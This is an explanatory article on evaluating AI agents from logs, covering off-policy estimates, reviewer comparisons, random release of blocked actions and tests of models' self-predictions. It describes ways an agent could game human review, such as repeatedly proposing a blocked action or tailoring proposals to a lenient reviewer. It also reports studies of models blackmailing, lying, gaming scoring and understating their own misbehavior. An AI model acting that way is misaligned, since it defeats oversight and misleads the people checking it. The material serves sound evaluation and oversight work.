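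The researchers showed the model's advice to critical-care physicians in an experiment with 228 participants and six difficult written cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment. Always following the single recommended treatment would have led to an optimal choice in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose optimally in 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. They often replaced a poor recommendation with a similar but better treatment. A physician with advice follows a different policy from both the doctors' old one and the model's, and the retrospective estimate didn't evaluate it. Such estimates have the same limitation for an agent whose proposals go to a reviewer, because the reviewer may behave differently when the proposals change.

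### What is different about language models

Medical researchers have to estimate propensities because nobody knows how likely a doctor was to give a drug. The software running a language model can save the exact probability of each token the sampler picks. The saved values must reflect the temperature setting and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, since both change the probabilities. If the company also saves the model's full input, it can rule out hidden confounding in the model's own choices, as it can for an automated reviewer. It is best to save both when the model runs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that a company may later have deleted the model, or that the model may run behind an interface that doesn't reveal probabilities.

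The saved probability is for a specific text, however, and many texts can express the same action. Suppose the old agent acts directly in 20% of cases, using one wording in 15% and another in 5%. The new version uses the first wording in 5% of cases and the second in 55%. The weights for the two texts are 1/3 and 11, although the weight for the action is still 3. Weighting by text still gives the right estimate on average, but the average squared weight rises from 2 to 6.3. If the new version used a wording that the old one never produced, overlap would fail for that text even though both versions act directly.

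The analyst can estimate how likely each version is to act directly by giving both the same logged prompt a few hundred times and counting how often each proposes to do so, without running anything in the real environment. Sampling is necessary because adding up the probabilities of every text that leads to an action is impossible in practice. This works if the analyst counts texts as the same action only when they have the same effect, since two commands that look alike may delete different files.

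The software between the model and its environment can also change the action. In one logged household game, the model tried to go to the garbage can, where it already was. This wasn't a valid move, so the software substituted the valid command that shared the most words with the model's text, which sent the agent to a cabinet. The logged result came from going to the cabinet, so an analyst who weighted it using the probability of the model's text would be using the probability of the wrong action.

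A temperature of 0 causes a more basic problem. If the choice comes down to one token, a model that gives direct action a probability of 20% and asking 80% will ask every time. Its log then establishes only the range from 0.32 to 0.92. The agent's actual chance of acting directly was zero, so the saved 20% is not a propensity. The replay studies found that some variation remains even at this setting, but nobody records its probability. Liu, Xiong and colleagues collected their logs at temperature 0 and used token probabilities as stand-ins for propensities, which they acknowledge. Their poor results for weighting are therefore partly due to how they made the logs. A company that expects to evaluate new versions from its logs should keep some randomness in low-stakes choices.

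Exact token probabilities also don't account for the reviewer's decision. An agent's log contains the chance that it proposed an action, but the outcome depends on whether someone approved it. In the data set of 1,000 reviewed actions, reviewers approved 80%. To estimate the harm rate if every action ran, an analyst could give each approved action a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The 40 approved actions that were harmful would then count as 50, and the estimate would be 5%, the same wrong answer as before. Harmful actions had only a 40% chance of approval, so their correct weight is 2.5, which gives the true count of 100. The analyst can't learn that approval rate from the logs. A company can create known propensities by releasing some blocked actions at random, which is the subject of the next section.

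### Borrowing from similar cases

When overlap fails only in some situations, cases from nearby situations may help. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that an action's expected outcome changes gradually, differing by at most *L* × *d* between two situations a distance *d* apart. The analyst chooses the measure of distance and the limit *L*.

If the old policy never took the action in a situation, each supported situation gives a range for the outcome there, equal to the supported situation's estimated outcome plus or minus *L* × *d*. The true value must lie in all of these ranges, so the analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Khan and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the tightest possible bounds under the assumption. Unsupported situations never narrow each other's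 ranges, because a limit derived through another unsupported situation is at least as loose as the direct limit from a supported one.

Suppose half of the agent's tasks are small and half are large. On small tasks, the old agent acted directly 20% of the time, with the success rates given earlier. On large tasks it always asked, and asking succeeded 80% of the time, as it did on small tasks. The new version would act directly on 60% of each kind. Its success rate would be 0.68 on small tasks and between 0.32 and 0.92 on large ones, or between 0.50 and 0.80 overall. If the two kinds of task are 0.2 apart and *L* is 1, direct action must succeed on large tasks between 40% and 80% of the time, and the overall range shrinks to between 0.62 and 0.74. The method would not help if the old agent had never acted directly on any task, because there would be no results of direct action to extrapolate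 from.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random, so the researchers could simulate a more selective policy by discarding the visits that didn't fit it, then check their bounds against the full data. They evaluated four new policies, for which 4.3% to 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap. With *L* at 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. An outcome model alone overestimated the click rates.

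The result depends on *L*. Data can show that a value of *L* is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough. In another test, the researchers repeatedly drew 10,000 cases from a biological data set. With *L* at 2, the bounds contained the true value in only 9.5% of repetitions, mostly because the fitted outcomes already changed faster than *L* allowed. With *L* at 3, they contained it in 96.9%. But outcomes may change much faster where the old policy never acted, perhaps for the same reason that it never acted there. Khan and colleagues therefore advise looking for a break-even value of *L*, like the break-even gap for blocked actions. For example, one of the Yahoo policies was certain to reach a click rate of 4.5% as long as *L* was at most 0.5.

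For language-model agents, the distance measure may be the harder choice. The usual numerical representations of text place sentences with similar topics close together, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues warn that two observations that differ only by a negation can be close together yet lead to entirely different results. For example, "the backup has finished" and "the backup has not finished" are nearly the same sentence, but deleting the original is safe only if the backup has finished. Measures such as the number of files affected or the age of the last backup are more suitable, if the logs contain them.

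Tamano looks for overlap in an earlier situation rather than the current one. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from acting directly while a server is busy. Among tasks for which the server was equally busy an hour before they arrived, some will have arrived when it was quiet, so the agent will have acted directly on some of them. The method calculates the weights from the earlier situation and uses an outcome model for the current one. It is correct if the model's error doesn't depend on the current load, given the earlier load and the action. That condition can't be fully tested with the logs, because they contain no direct actions taken while the server was busy.

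### Simulating the environment from logs

An analyst can also estimate a new agent's performance without reweighting old tasks, by training a world model, a program that learns from the logs how an environment responds to actions, and running the agent in it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues built one for language-model agents. Each simulated task starts from an opening situation taken from the logs. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation and predicts the reward, and the two alternate until the world model predicts that the task is over. The estimate is the average score over 32 or 64 simulated tasks.

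The world model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. It produces a compact numerical version of the whole next observation at once, which avoids the errors that an early wrong word can cause later in a sentence when a model writes word by word. Errors can still build up from one action to the next.

The researchers trained it on 256 to 744 logged tasks per data set, from benchmarks for question answering, science experiments, household chores and online shopping. They then took agents that had not produced the logs and made five versions of each by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. In five comparisons, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. A sixth comparison, with ten versions of two agents, gave 0.81. Across all six, the average correlation was 0.48 for self-normalised weighting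 and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimate.

This test is easier than it sounds because an agent that acts more randomly generally does worse, so a method can rank the five versions well from their randomness alone. One competing method at first scored about 0.9 in every comparison only because its formula automatically gave lower values for more randomness. After Liu, Xiong and colleagues corrected that flaw, the method's average fell to 0.10. Five versions are also very few, and for one household agent the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00.

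The estimated scores themselves were far too high:

| Benchmark | Agent, true | Agent, estimated | Random actions, true | Random actions, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household chores | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Online shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

On household chores, random actions never succeeded in the real environment but scored 0.778 in the world model. Because successes were rare, the researchers repeated each successful task five times in the training data, which may have contributed to the high score.

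The method steers each simulated observation toward futures in which the new agent's likely actions fit well, but the derivation behind this steering also contains a mistake. It drops the old agent's probabilities partway through, and so concludes that a perfect world model with steering would reproduce the new agent's tasks exactly. If those probabilities are kept, the steering term cancels out, as it should, because an environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which agent took it. Steering did improve the rankings in tests, perhaps by compensating for other errors, but it can also make the simulated world more convenient for the agent than the real one.

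Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest using the world model to rank candidates, then running a few live tests on the best ones or those hardest to tell apart. That is reasonable where live tests are expensive but safe. A company that needs to know whether an agent causes harm in fewer than 1% of tasks can't use a simulator that is off by 50 points.

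## Learning from reviewers who differ and from random release

The worst-case range of 4% to 24% for the 1,000 invented actions did not take into account that the company assigned them to reviewers A and B at random. Each reviewer's log gives a separate worst-case range. A's 500 actions included 10 harms and 150 blocks, so A's range is 10/500 to 160/500, or 2% to 32%. B's range is 6% to 16%.

Random assignment makes the two batches alike apart from chance, so the true harm rate should lie in both ranges. They overlap from 6% to 16%, which is half the width of the original range and requires no assumption about how dangerous the blocked actions were. Unlike the original range, which was certain for these 1,000 actions, the new one relies on A's batch resembling B's. Allowing for sampling error at each end widens the new range to about 4% to 19%.

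A's log adds nothing here, because A's range contains all of B's. But a less lenient reviewer's log can still narrow the range. Suppose a third reviewer, C, also received 500 random actions and approved 440, of which 5 were harmful. B's log shows that at least 6% of actions are harmful, because 30 of 500 did harm. C's log shows that at least 87% are harmless, because 435 of 500 ran without harm. Together, the two logs put the share of harmful actions between 6% and 13%.

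Chen, Li and Mao (2025) prove in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that this method works for any number of reviewers. The analyst computes each reviewer's range, then keeps the highest lower end and the lowest upper end. Every value in between is consistent with the data, so narrowing the range further requires extra assumptions.

Chen and colleagues treat the assignment to a reviewer as an instrument, the economists' term for something that changes a decision but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. For this to work, the reviewers must differ in what they approve, the assignment must be unrelated to how dangerous the action is, and the reviewer must affect the recorded outcome only by approving or blocking the action.

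### What B's extra approvals show

An analyst can learn more by assuming that B would approve everything A would approve. B approved 100 more actions than A and let through 20 more harmful ones, so about 20% of the actions that only B would approve are harmful. With 500 actions per reviewer, this estimate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

At 70% approval, 2% of all assigned actions cause harm, and at 90% approval, 6% do. The true rate at full approval is 10%, but extending a straight line through the first two rates gives 8%.

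| Group of actions | Share of all actions | Harmful within the group | Harm added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would approve | 70% | 2.9% | 2 points |
| Only B would approve | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Both would block | 10% | 40% (hidden) | 4 points |

The straight line is correct only if the last group is as dangerous as the middle one. But B approves nearly everything and blocks only the actions that look worst, 40% of which are harmful. If the analyst assumes only that the last group is *at least* as dangerous as the middle one, 8% becomes a lower bound and the range is 8% to 16%.

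Another way to get a single number is the standard formula for instruments. In this example it is

overall rate = (B's harm rate − A's harm rate) / (B's approval rate − A's approval rate)

where both harm rates are shares of all assigned actions. This gives (6% − 2%) / (90% − 70%), or 20%, which is twice the true rate and above the 16% upper bound. The calculation is the same as the one for B's extra approvals. The formula treats those approvals as typical of all actions, which they aren't.

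Chen and colleagues show that the formula requires the effect of switching reviewers on the chance of approval to be unrelated to how dangerous the action is, once the analyst has accounted for the recorded features. This holds if, for example, every reviewer uses hidden information in the same way, so that a lenient reviewer raises every action's chance of approval by the same number of percentage points. The invented data violate this condition, because switching from A to B raises the approval rate from 76% to 93% for harmless actions and from 20% to 60% for harmful ones. With a large enough log in these proportions, the analyst could detect the violation because the formula's answer would fall outside the range.

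They consider this condition too strong for many real cases. In their experiments, they took 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, simulated ten loan officers with different standards, and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers would have refused. Even when the condition held, classifiers trained on the ranges predicted repayment more accurately than classifiers trained on the exact formula. They suspect this is because the formula divides one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable.

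### Contraction

The company may care less about full approval than about whether some new rule would do better than its reviewers. The contraction method from *The Selective Labels Problem* starts with the most lenient reviewer's approvals and shrinks them:

1. Choose an approval rate *r* to test. It can't be higher than the most lenient reviewer's.
2. Take all *N* actions assigned to that reviewer, and leave the blocked ones blocked.
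3. Rank the approved actions by the new rule's prediction of risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until *r* × *N* actions remain.
5. Count the harmful actions among those that remain, and divide by *N*.

Suppose the company wants to test a rule at 80% approval. B, the most lenient reviewer, approved 450 out of 500. To get down to 400 approvals, the rule removes the 50 it ranks as riskiest, which include 15 of B's 30 harmful approvals. The remaining 15 give a failure rate of 15/500, or 3%.

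The company's current arrangement, which sends half the actions to each reviewer, also approves 80% and has a failure rate of 4%. The rule therefore looks better, but with only 15 harmful actions, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the rule might be no improvement.

Contraction requires that cases are assigned to reviewers at random, that the reviewers differ in leniency, and that the most lenient reviewer has handled many cases. The log doesn't have to record everything the reviewers noticed, because an action that the most lenient reviewer blocked for an unrecorded reason stays blocked.

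This is also the method's main weakness, because it tests B and the rule together. If the company replaced B with the rule, the rule might approve some of the actions that B blocked, say 20 of the 50. To keep approval at 80%, it would then have to block 70 of B's approvals instead of 50. If those 70 contained 18 harmful actions, 12 known harms would remain, plus 0 to 20 among the newly approved actions. The failure rate would be between 2.4% and 6.4%, so the company couldn't tell from the data whether the rule beats the current 4%. The 3% applies to the rule alone only if it would also block everything B blocked.

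*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), by several of the same researchers, examined how machine learning could improve New York judges' bail decisions, which determine where defendants await trial. According to Chen and colleagues, the two projects used contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing repeat offenses. This does not show that algorithms outperform judges in general, and it covers only release rates that the most lenient judges had actually reached.

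Beyond those rates, an analyst has to extrapolate to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, because that judge's cases would show how often all defendants miss court or offend again. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, also used the nearly random assignment of New York judges to measure whether an algorithm's inputs differ between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They report that correcting for the missing outcomes both removed this kind of discrimination and made the predictions more accurate. Any such extrapolation can go wrong as the straight line did, especially if even the most lenient judges jail many people.

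### When differences between reviewers mislead

Suppose the company stops assigning actions at random. It gives A the riskier half, where 14% of actions are harmful, and B the safer half, where 6% are. The overall rate is still 10%. B now approves 470 actions, of which 10 cause harm, and blocks 30, so B's range is 2% to 8%. A's numbers are unchanged, so A's range is still 2% to 32%. An analyst who assumes random assignment would report 2% to 8%, which excludes the true overall rate of 10%.

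An analyst can check whether work was assigned to reviewers at random by comparing reviewer A's batch with reviewer B's. If A received far more deletions than B, the assignment wasn't random. It may still be random within groups, for instance if A works nights and B works days but each shares the work randomly with colleagues on the same shift. The analyst can then compare reviewers within each shift. Similar batches make random assignment more plausible but don't rule out hidden confounding.

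The agent also shouldn't know who will review its work. If it phrases commands more carefully for A, or saves the questionable ones for B, the two reviewers are no longer judging the same kind of proposals, even if the company assigned tasks to them by coin flip.

Reviewers can also disagree about which actions are risky, not just about how much risk to accept. B might refuse 40 harmless actions that A would approve, and approve 140 that A would block, 20 of them harmful. B would still have 100 more approvals and 20 more harms in the log than A, but the actions that only B would approve would be harmful 14% of the time instead of 20%. The table of three groups and any extrapolation from it therefore depend on how the reviewers rank actions. The range of 6% to 16% doesn't, and neither does contraction, which uses only B's log.

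Sometimes the records reveal such disagreement. Reviewer C approved 90 more actions than A but let through 5 fewer harmful ones. If C approved everything A would approve, C should have let through at least as many harmful actions as A, so either C ranks risk differently or the difference is luck. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) develops formal tests of the assumptions behind comparisons between judges. It cites an argument that the usual version of these assumptions requires the data to look as if all judges had the same skill. That is hard to believe of judges, and probably harder to believe of a mixture of people and classifiers. The paper's weaker version lets judges with different recorded characteristics differ in skill and disagree about individual defendants. For AI reviewers, this might mean comparing human reviewers only with each other, and likewise for classifiers.

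Differences between reviewers can't show what would have happened if an action that every reviewer blocks had gone ahead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the reviewers' agreement as evidence. Chen and colleagues describe the method as filling in a bad outcome for cases that several decision-makers consistently reject. This is reasonable when the agreement reflects expert knowledge, for example when doctors all decline to operate on the same kind of patient.

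But reviewers can share a mistake. Suppose both reviewers always block commands containing the word "kill", which sounds alarming but often only stops a frozen program. B's batch has 25 of these, and only 10 would have done harm. An analyst who counts all 25 as harmful raises the lower end of the range from 30/500 to 55/500, or 11%, and again excludes the true rate of 10%. If ten more reviewers with the same habit agreed, the analyst would be more confident but would have no new evidence about what the commands do.

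### Randomizing the advice instead of the reviewer

Random assignment can show how much two reviewers differ even when neither one's accuracy is known. A approved 340 harmless actions and B approved 420. Their batches contain about the same number of harmless actions, so B must have wrongly blocked about 80 fewer than A. A actually wrongly blocked 110 and B wrongly blocked 30, but the analyst can learn only the difference from the log.

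B also let through 20 more harmful actions. B is therefore the better reviewer if a missed harm is less than four times as bad as a wrongly blocked action, and A is better if it is more than four times as bad.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning to test whether a risk score helps a judge. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing either sets cash bail or releases the person without requiring a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and made the final decision in all of them.

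Since the two halves contain similar people, the trial identifies how the recommendation changes both kinds of error: releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and setting bail for someone who would not have been arrested if released. This works only if the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not know whether the judge saw it. One case also must not influence the next, and the researchers used only first arrests to make that more plausible.

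The analysis covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial's enrollment, and 25% of the cases involved a new crime. The judge followed the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. None of the changes in error rates was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that seeing the recommendation improved the judge's decisions.

It is harder to tell how the PSA would do without a judge, since it never decided any cases. The researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in each case, so the outcome is missing only where the PSA would have released someone and the judge set bail. This happened in 9.4% of the cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, according to an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). The PSA was wrong in all of these cases if everyone would have been arrested again after release,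 and the judge was wrong in all of them if no one would have been. The difference between their error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range about 19 points wide, which is twice 9.4.

In the other half of the trial, where the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in this direction only 7.4% of the time, which cuts the uncertainty to about 15 points. The analyst can also combine the two halves, as with reviewers B and C. D'Amour explains that this gives a tighter range than contraction, which compares the AI with the single most lenient decision-maker.

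The PSA's advice was harsher than the judge's decisions. In the half of cases where the judge didn't see the advice, following it would have meant setting bail 36.5% of the time, compared with the judge's 25.2%. Even under the assumptions most favorable to the PSA, following it would have led to unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge's decisions did. The difference in wrong releases was generally not significant.

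Whether the judge or the PSA is better overall depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. The earlier version put this threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below the thresholds, the data can't show which is better, and the PSA wasn't clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The paper's summary, that replacing the judge with the algorithm gives worse classification, is therefore a little too strong for new crimes, because the comparison is inconclusive if the two errors are equally bad.

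Ben-Michael and colleagues then ran Llama 3, an open language model, on the same cases. Llama 3 had played no part in the trial, but the method can evaluate any system that can make a decision from the recorded inputs. It was also harsher than the judge and would have set bail unnecessarily more often.

In these results, whether a decision is correct depends only on what the person would do if released without bail. However, some people pay cash bail and go home, and others stay in jail after the judge releases them because another authority is holding them. The researchers describe the analysis as an illustration of the method on interim data, not the trial's final result.

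A company could copy the design by showing its reviewers a classifier's recommendation for a random half of an agent's proposals. Nothing would run without a reviewer's approval, and the company would learn whether the classifier helps. It would also get a range for how well the classifier would perform alone, and that range would be narrow if the classifier rarely recommended approving proposals that the reviewers blocked.

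### Releasing some blocked actions at random

The most direct way to learn about blocked actions is to let a few of them run. The company does this only where it can reverse the effects or run the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Assume for now that all 200 blocked actions meet this condition. Suppose the company releases 20 of them at random, and 6 cause harm.

Six out of 20 is 30%, so the best estimate is that 60 of the 200 blocked actions were harmful and the overall rate is 10%. With such a small sample, the rate among blocked actions could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which puts the overall rate between about 6% and 15%. This range is only slightly narrower than the one from the two reviewers' logs, but it doesn't depend on how the company assigned actions to them. Random release also gives a best estimate within the range, and the range narrows as the company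 releases more blocked actions. The earlier replay of 50 blocked actions, 15 of them harmful, would narrow it to about 8% to 12%.

Some blocked actions will be impossible to reverse or sandbox, and these are probably among the most dangerous. If only 120 of the 200 qualify for release, the 20 released actions represent only those 120. The other 80 could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the overall range becomes 5% to 19%. Applying the 30% to all 200 would assume that the actions too dangerous to test are no more harmful than the ones the company tested.

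The company can give some actions a higher chance of release than others, as long as it records each probability so that it can use them to weight the results. For example, it might release half of the minor, easily reversed actions and one in 50 of the more worrying ones.

Running 20 actions in a sandbox takes computing time and some engineering. Running them live would cause six real harms and let 14 useful pieces of work go ahead. The company would learn from the harms, but its customers would suffer most of them. That is hard to justify unless the customers have agreed or the company can fully repair the damage. An action should count as reversible only if someone has tested the reversal. For actions that reach people outside the company, such as emails, randomizing the reviewer or the advice is usually better, because someone still has to approve each action.

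Lenders can run a similar experiment. *Reject Inference and Sample Selection*, a chapter in an online textbook, describes a lender that funds about 550 of every 1,000 applicants. In an accept-all experiment, a lender funds everyone in a random sample of its applicants, whatever their scores. A sample of 100 would include about 45 people this lender would normally refuse. The sample corresponds to the imaginary judge who releases everyone, so its default rate estimates the rate for all applicants without extrapolation.

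The lender loses money on the extra defaults, and some borrowers end up with a debt they can't repay. Making the loans small limits the damage, but people may repay a small loan and default on a large one, so the results are weaker evidence about the loans the lender wants to make. Refusing people also has a cost, because some of the 45 would have been good customers.

A system that never runs such experiments can keep making the same mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example in which everyone would repay a loan, but the current model approves only one applicant in ten. The lender retrains the model on the people it approved, all of whom repaid. The new model becomes as confident as its settings allow that the approved type of applicant repays and, because of how it is built, equally confident that the other type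 doesn't. More retraining doesn't help, because the lender never observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. A classifier that reviews an agent's commands and learns only from the ones it approved could go wrong in the same way.

Valdrighi and colleagues also study how people change their behavior in response to the model that judges them. An agent may adapt to its reviewers too, particularly if training rewards it for getting actions approved. Random release shows how harmful the blocked actions are under the current reviewers, but the agent might propose different actions under a more lenient policy.

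An agent can also exploit random release by proposing a blocked action repeatedly. If each blocked proposal has a 10% chance of running live, ten attempts give the action a 65% chance of running at least once. The company should therefore make the random draw once per task and apply the result to every repeat, including reworded ones.

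## Testing a model's own account of what it would have done

Replays take computing time, and releasing blocked actions can do damage. Asking the model for a self-prediction, its own account of what it would do or would have done, takes almost no computing time and carries almost no risk. To find out whether self-predictions are accurate, a tester has to collect them for branches that someone can run.

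People who trust these answers may be relying on any of three claims:

- The answer is accurate: it matches what the model does.
- The answer is specific: it fits this model better than a description of AI models in general would.
- The answer draws on privileged access: the model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't get from the same records.

A tester who only wants a forecast needs it to be accurate. The common idea that a model knows itself best also requires the forecast to be specific to that model and to use information an outsider couldn't have learned. Accuracy doesn't guarantee either, and a forecast can be specific to the model while using only information available to outsiders.

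### The protocol

1. Choose the situations, the behavior to measure and the rule for scoring it.
2. Ask the model for its predictions and save them before running anything. Ask in a separate conversation, so that the question can't influence the behavior.
3. Collect rival predictions that don't ask the model about itself.
4. Run each situation many times and measure how often the behavior occurs.
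5. Score all the predictions in the same way, on situations that played no part in choosing the wording of the questions.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. The numbers are invented.

| Subject | Measured rate | Self-prediction | Average measured rate of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| History | 40% | 20% | 45% |
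| Chemistry | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Each self-prediction is exactly half the measured rate, so the correlation between the two is 1. But the self-predictions are about 16 points too low on average, so a tester should score the level as well as the ranking. Even without self-predictions, a tester could get a correlation of 0.966 by using the other models' behavior to predict this model's. The perfect correlation may therefore show only that the model knows AI assistants give way more easily on law than on arithmetic.

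Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much room a test leaves for specific self-knowledge:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between this model's behavior and the average behavior of other models. The noise ceiling, *c*, is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach, given the chance variation in the measured rates. With very many runs, *c* is close to 1, so the share in the example is about 7% (1 − 0.966²). A tester who wants to detect self-knowledge has to pick behaviors that differ between models.

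The test also needs many situations. With only 23, a correlation of 0.24 has a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.59, so one model's result on one test is weak evidence.

### What the controls prevent

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question about AI agents in general | The model knows itself, when it only knows how AI assistants usually behave |
| Compare the model's answers with other models' behavior | The answers describe this model, when they fit every model equally well |
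| Predict from other models' measured behavior | The answers add information, when the situation alone explains the behavior |
| Give an outside model the same information | The model has privileged access, when any reader could have worked out the answer |
| Estimate the noise ceiling | The model doesn't know itself, when the measured rates were too noisy for anyone to predict |
| Ask the same question again | The model doesn't know itself, when its answers vary at random |
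| Ask in a way that requires no admission | The model doesn't know itself, when it is withholding the answer |
| Measure the behavior again after training | Training taught the model about itself, when it changed the behavior |

Most of these controls guard against giving the model too much credit, but the noise ceiling, the repeated question and the question without an admission guard against giving it too little.

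### Asking models about their own tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar ran this kind of test on nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. Six evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to pushback, gaming a test's scoring, misusing tools under pressure and lying under pressure. Two more measured how often an airline's customer-service agent broke company policy and how often it passed the customer to a human. The last tested whether an agent would blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die when its goals were threatened.

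The researchers settled their main claims before scoring the final set of situations. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what the model did.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
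| An outside model, shown the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, shown the items | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

The models could hardly predict their own behavior from a description alone. Showing them the exact items helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the noise. The models' answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (+0.25) as with their own (+0.27).

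The outside model might have won because it was a better reader, so the researchers had six of the models read their own and each other's records. A model did no better with its own record (+0.24) than with another model's (+0.25).

One result is more favorable to the models. When Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behavior could predict, the answers based on exact items still correlated slightly with what remained (+0.12, interval +0.05 to +0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items carefully and noticing something general that the average of these particular models didn't capture.

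The negative results mean more where there was more model-specific behavior to predict. For factual knowledge, the model-specific share was only about 4%, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. For the airline policy test it was about 97%, but that test had only seven situations, and the models saw only the opening of each conversation. Demographic bias is the best of the nine tests because the models differed a lot, there were 33 situations, and the items contained everything relevant. On that test, asking about the model itself and asking about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

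### The flattering bias

When the question asked about "you" instead of AI agents in general, the models predicted lower rates on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. The difference was 15 percentage points when they predicted from a description and 9 points when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it carries less weight than the claims they had fixed in advance.

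The wording probably explains part of the advantage of asking about AI agents in general (+0.16 against +0.04). A model asked "would you?" tends to state a policy ("I would not"), while a model asked about 100 AI agents is more likely to give an estimate. In a separate wording test, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. When the researchers also rewrote the description without the word "you", the two versions predicted behavior about equally badly (+0.07 and +0.06). So the advantage depends on how the tester phrases the rest of the prompt.

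The models might be able to predict their own behavior but misreport it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method used in surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave the model a list of behaviors, with and without the sensitive one, and asked only how many it would show. The difference between the two counts estimates how often the model would show the sensitive behavior, without requiring it to report that behavior directly. These estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behavior, so the method didn't reveal any hidden self-knowledge.

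Larger models didn't do detectably better, although the interval for the difference is wide (−0.12 to +0.17). The study also provides little evidence about models that almost never misbehave. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the model did nothing wrong in any situation. The study excluded these because a correlation needs some variation, but a self-prediction of 0% would have been correct for them. Such a prediction wouldn't show whether the model could predict its own rare failure, which is probably what a safety team cares about most.

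### Predicting the effect of one edit

A narrower question may be easier to answer. Instead of asking for a rate across many situations, a tester can ask whether one particular edit would have changed one particular behavior. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to collect such questions, with measured answers, from mostly real conversations. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
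2. An investigator model looks for something unexpected in the responses and writes a fixed yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model answers 30 more times and a separate classifier applies the fixed question to every response.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

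An investigator asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

Each experiment can be turned into a claim that an edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. This gap reduces labeling errors caused by chance. If a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the chance of measuring a change of at least 50 points is below one in 1,000 with 30 responses with the edit and 30 without it. With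 10 of each, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for training data, the chance is about 4%.

The false claims are plausible, because they are hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing. A language model that hasn't seen the result describes each edit, so that the wording doesn't hint at the result. Filters then remove claims with a vague cause, edits that changed two things at once, and results that didn't repeat. These choices make the test fairer but easier than real life, where causes are often vague. The main results were the same without the filters.

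#### Three tools that read a model's activations

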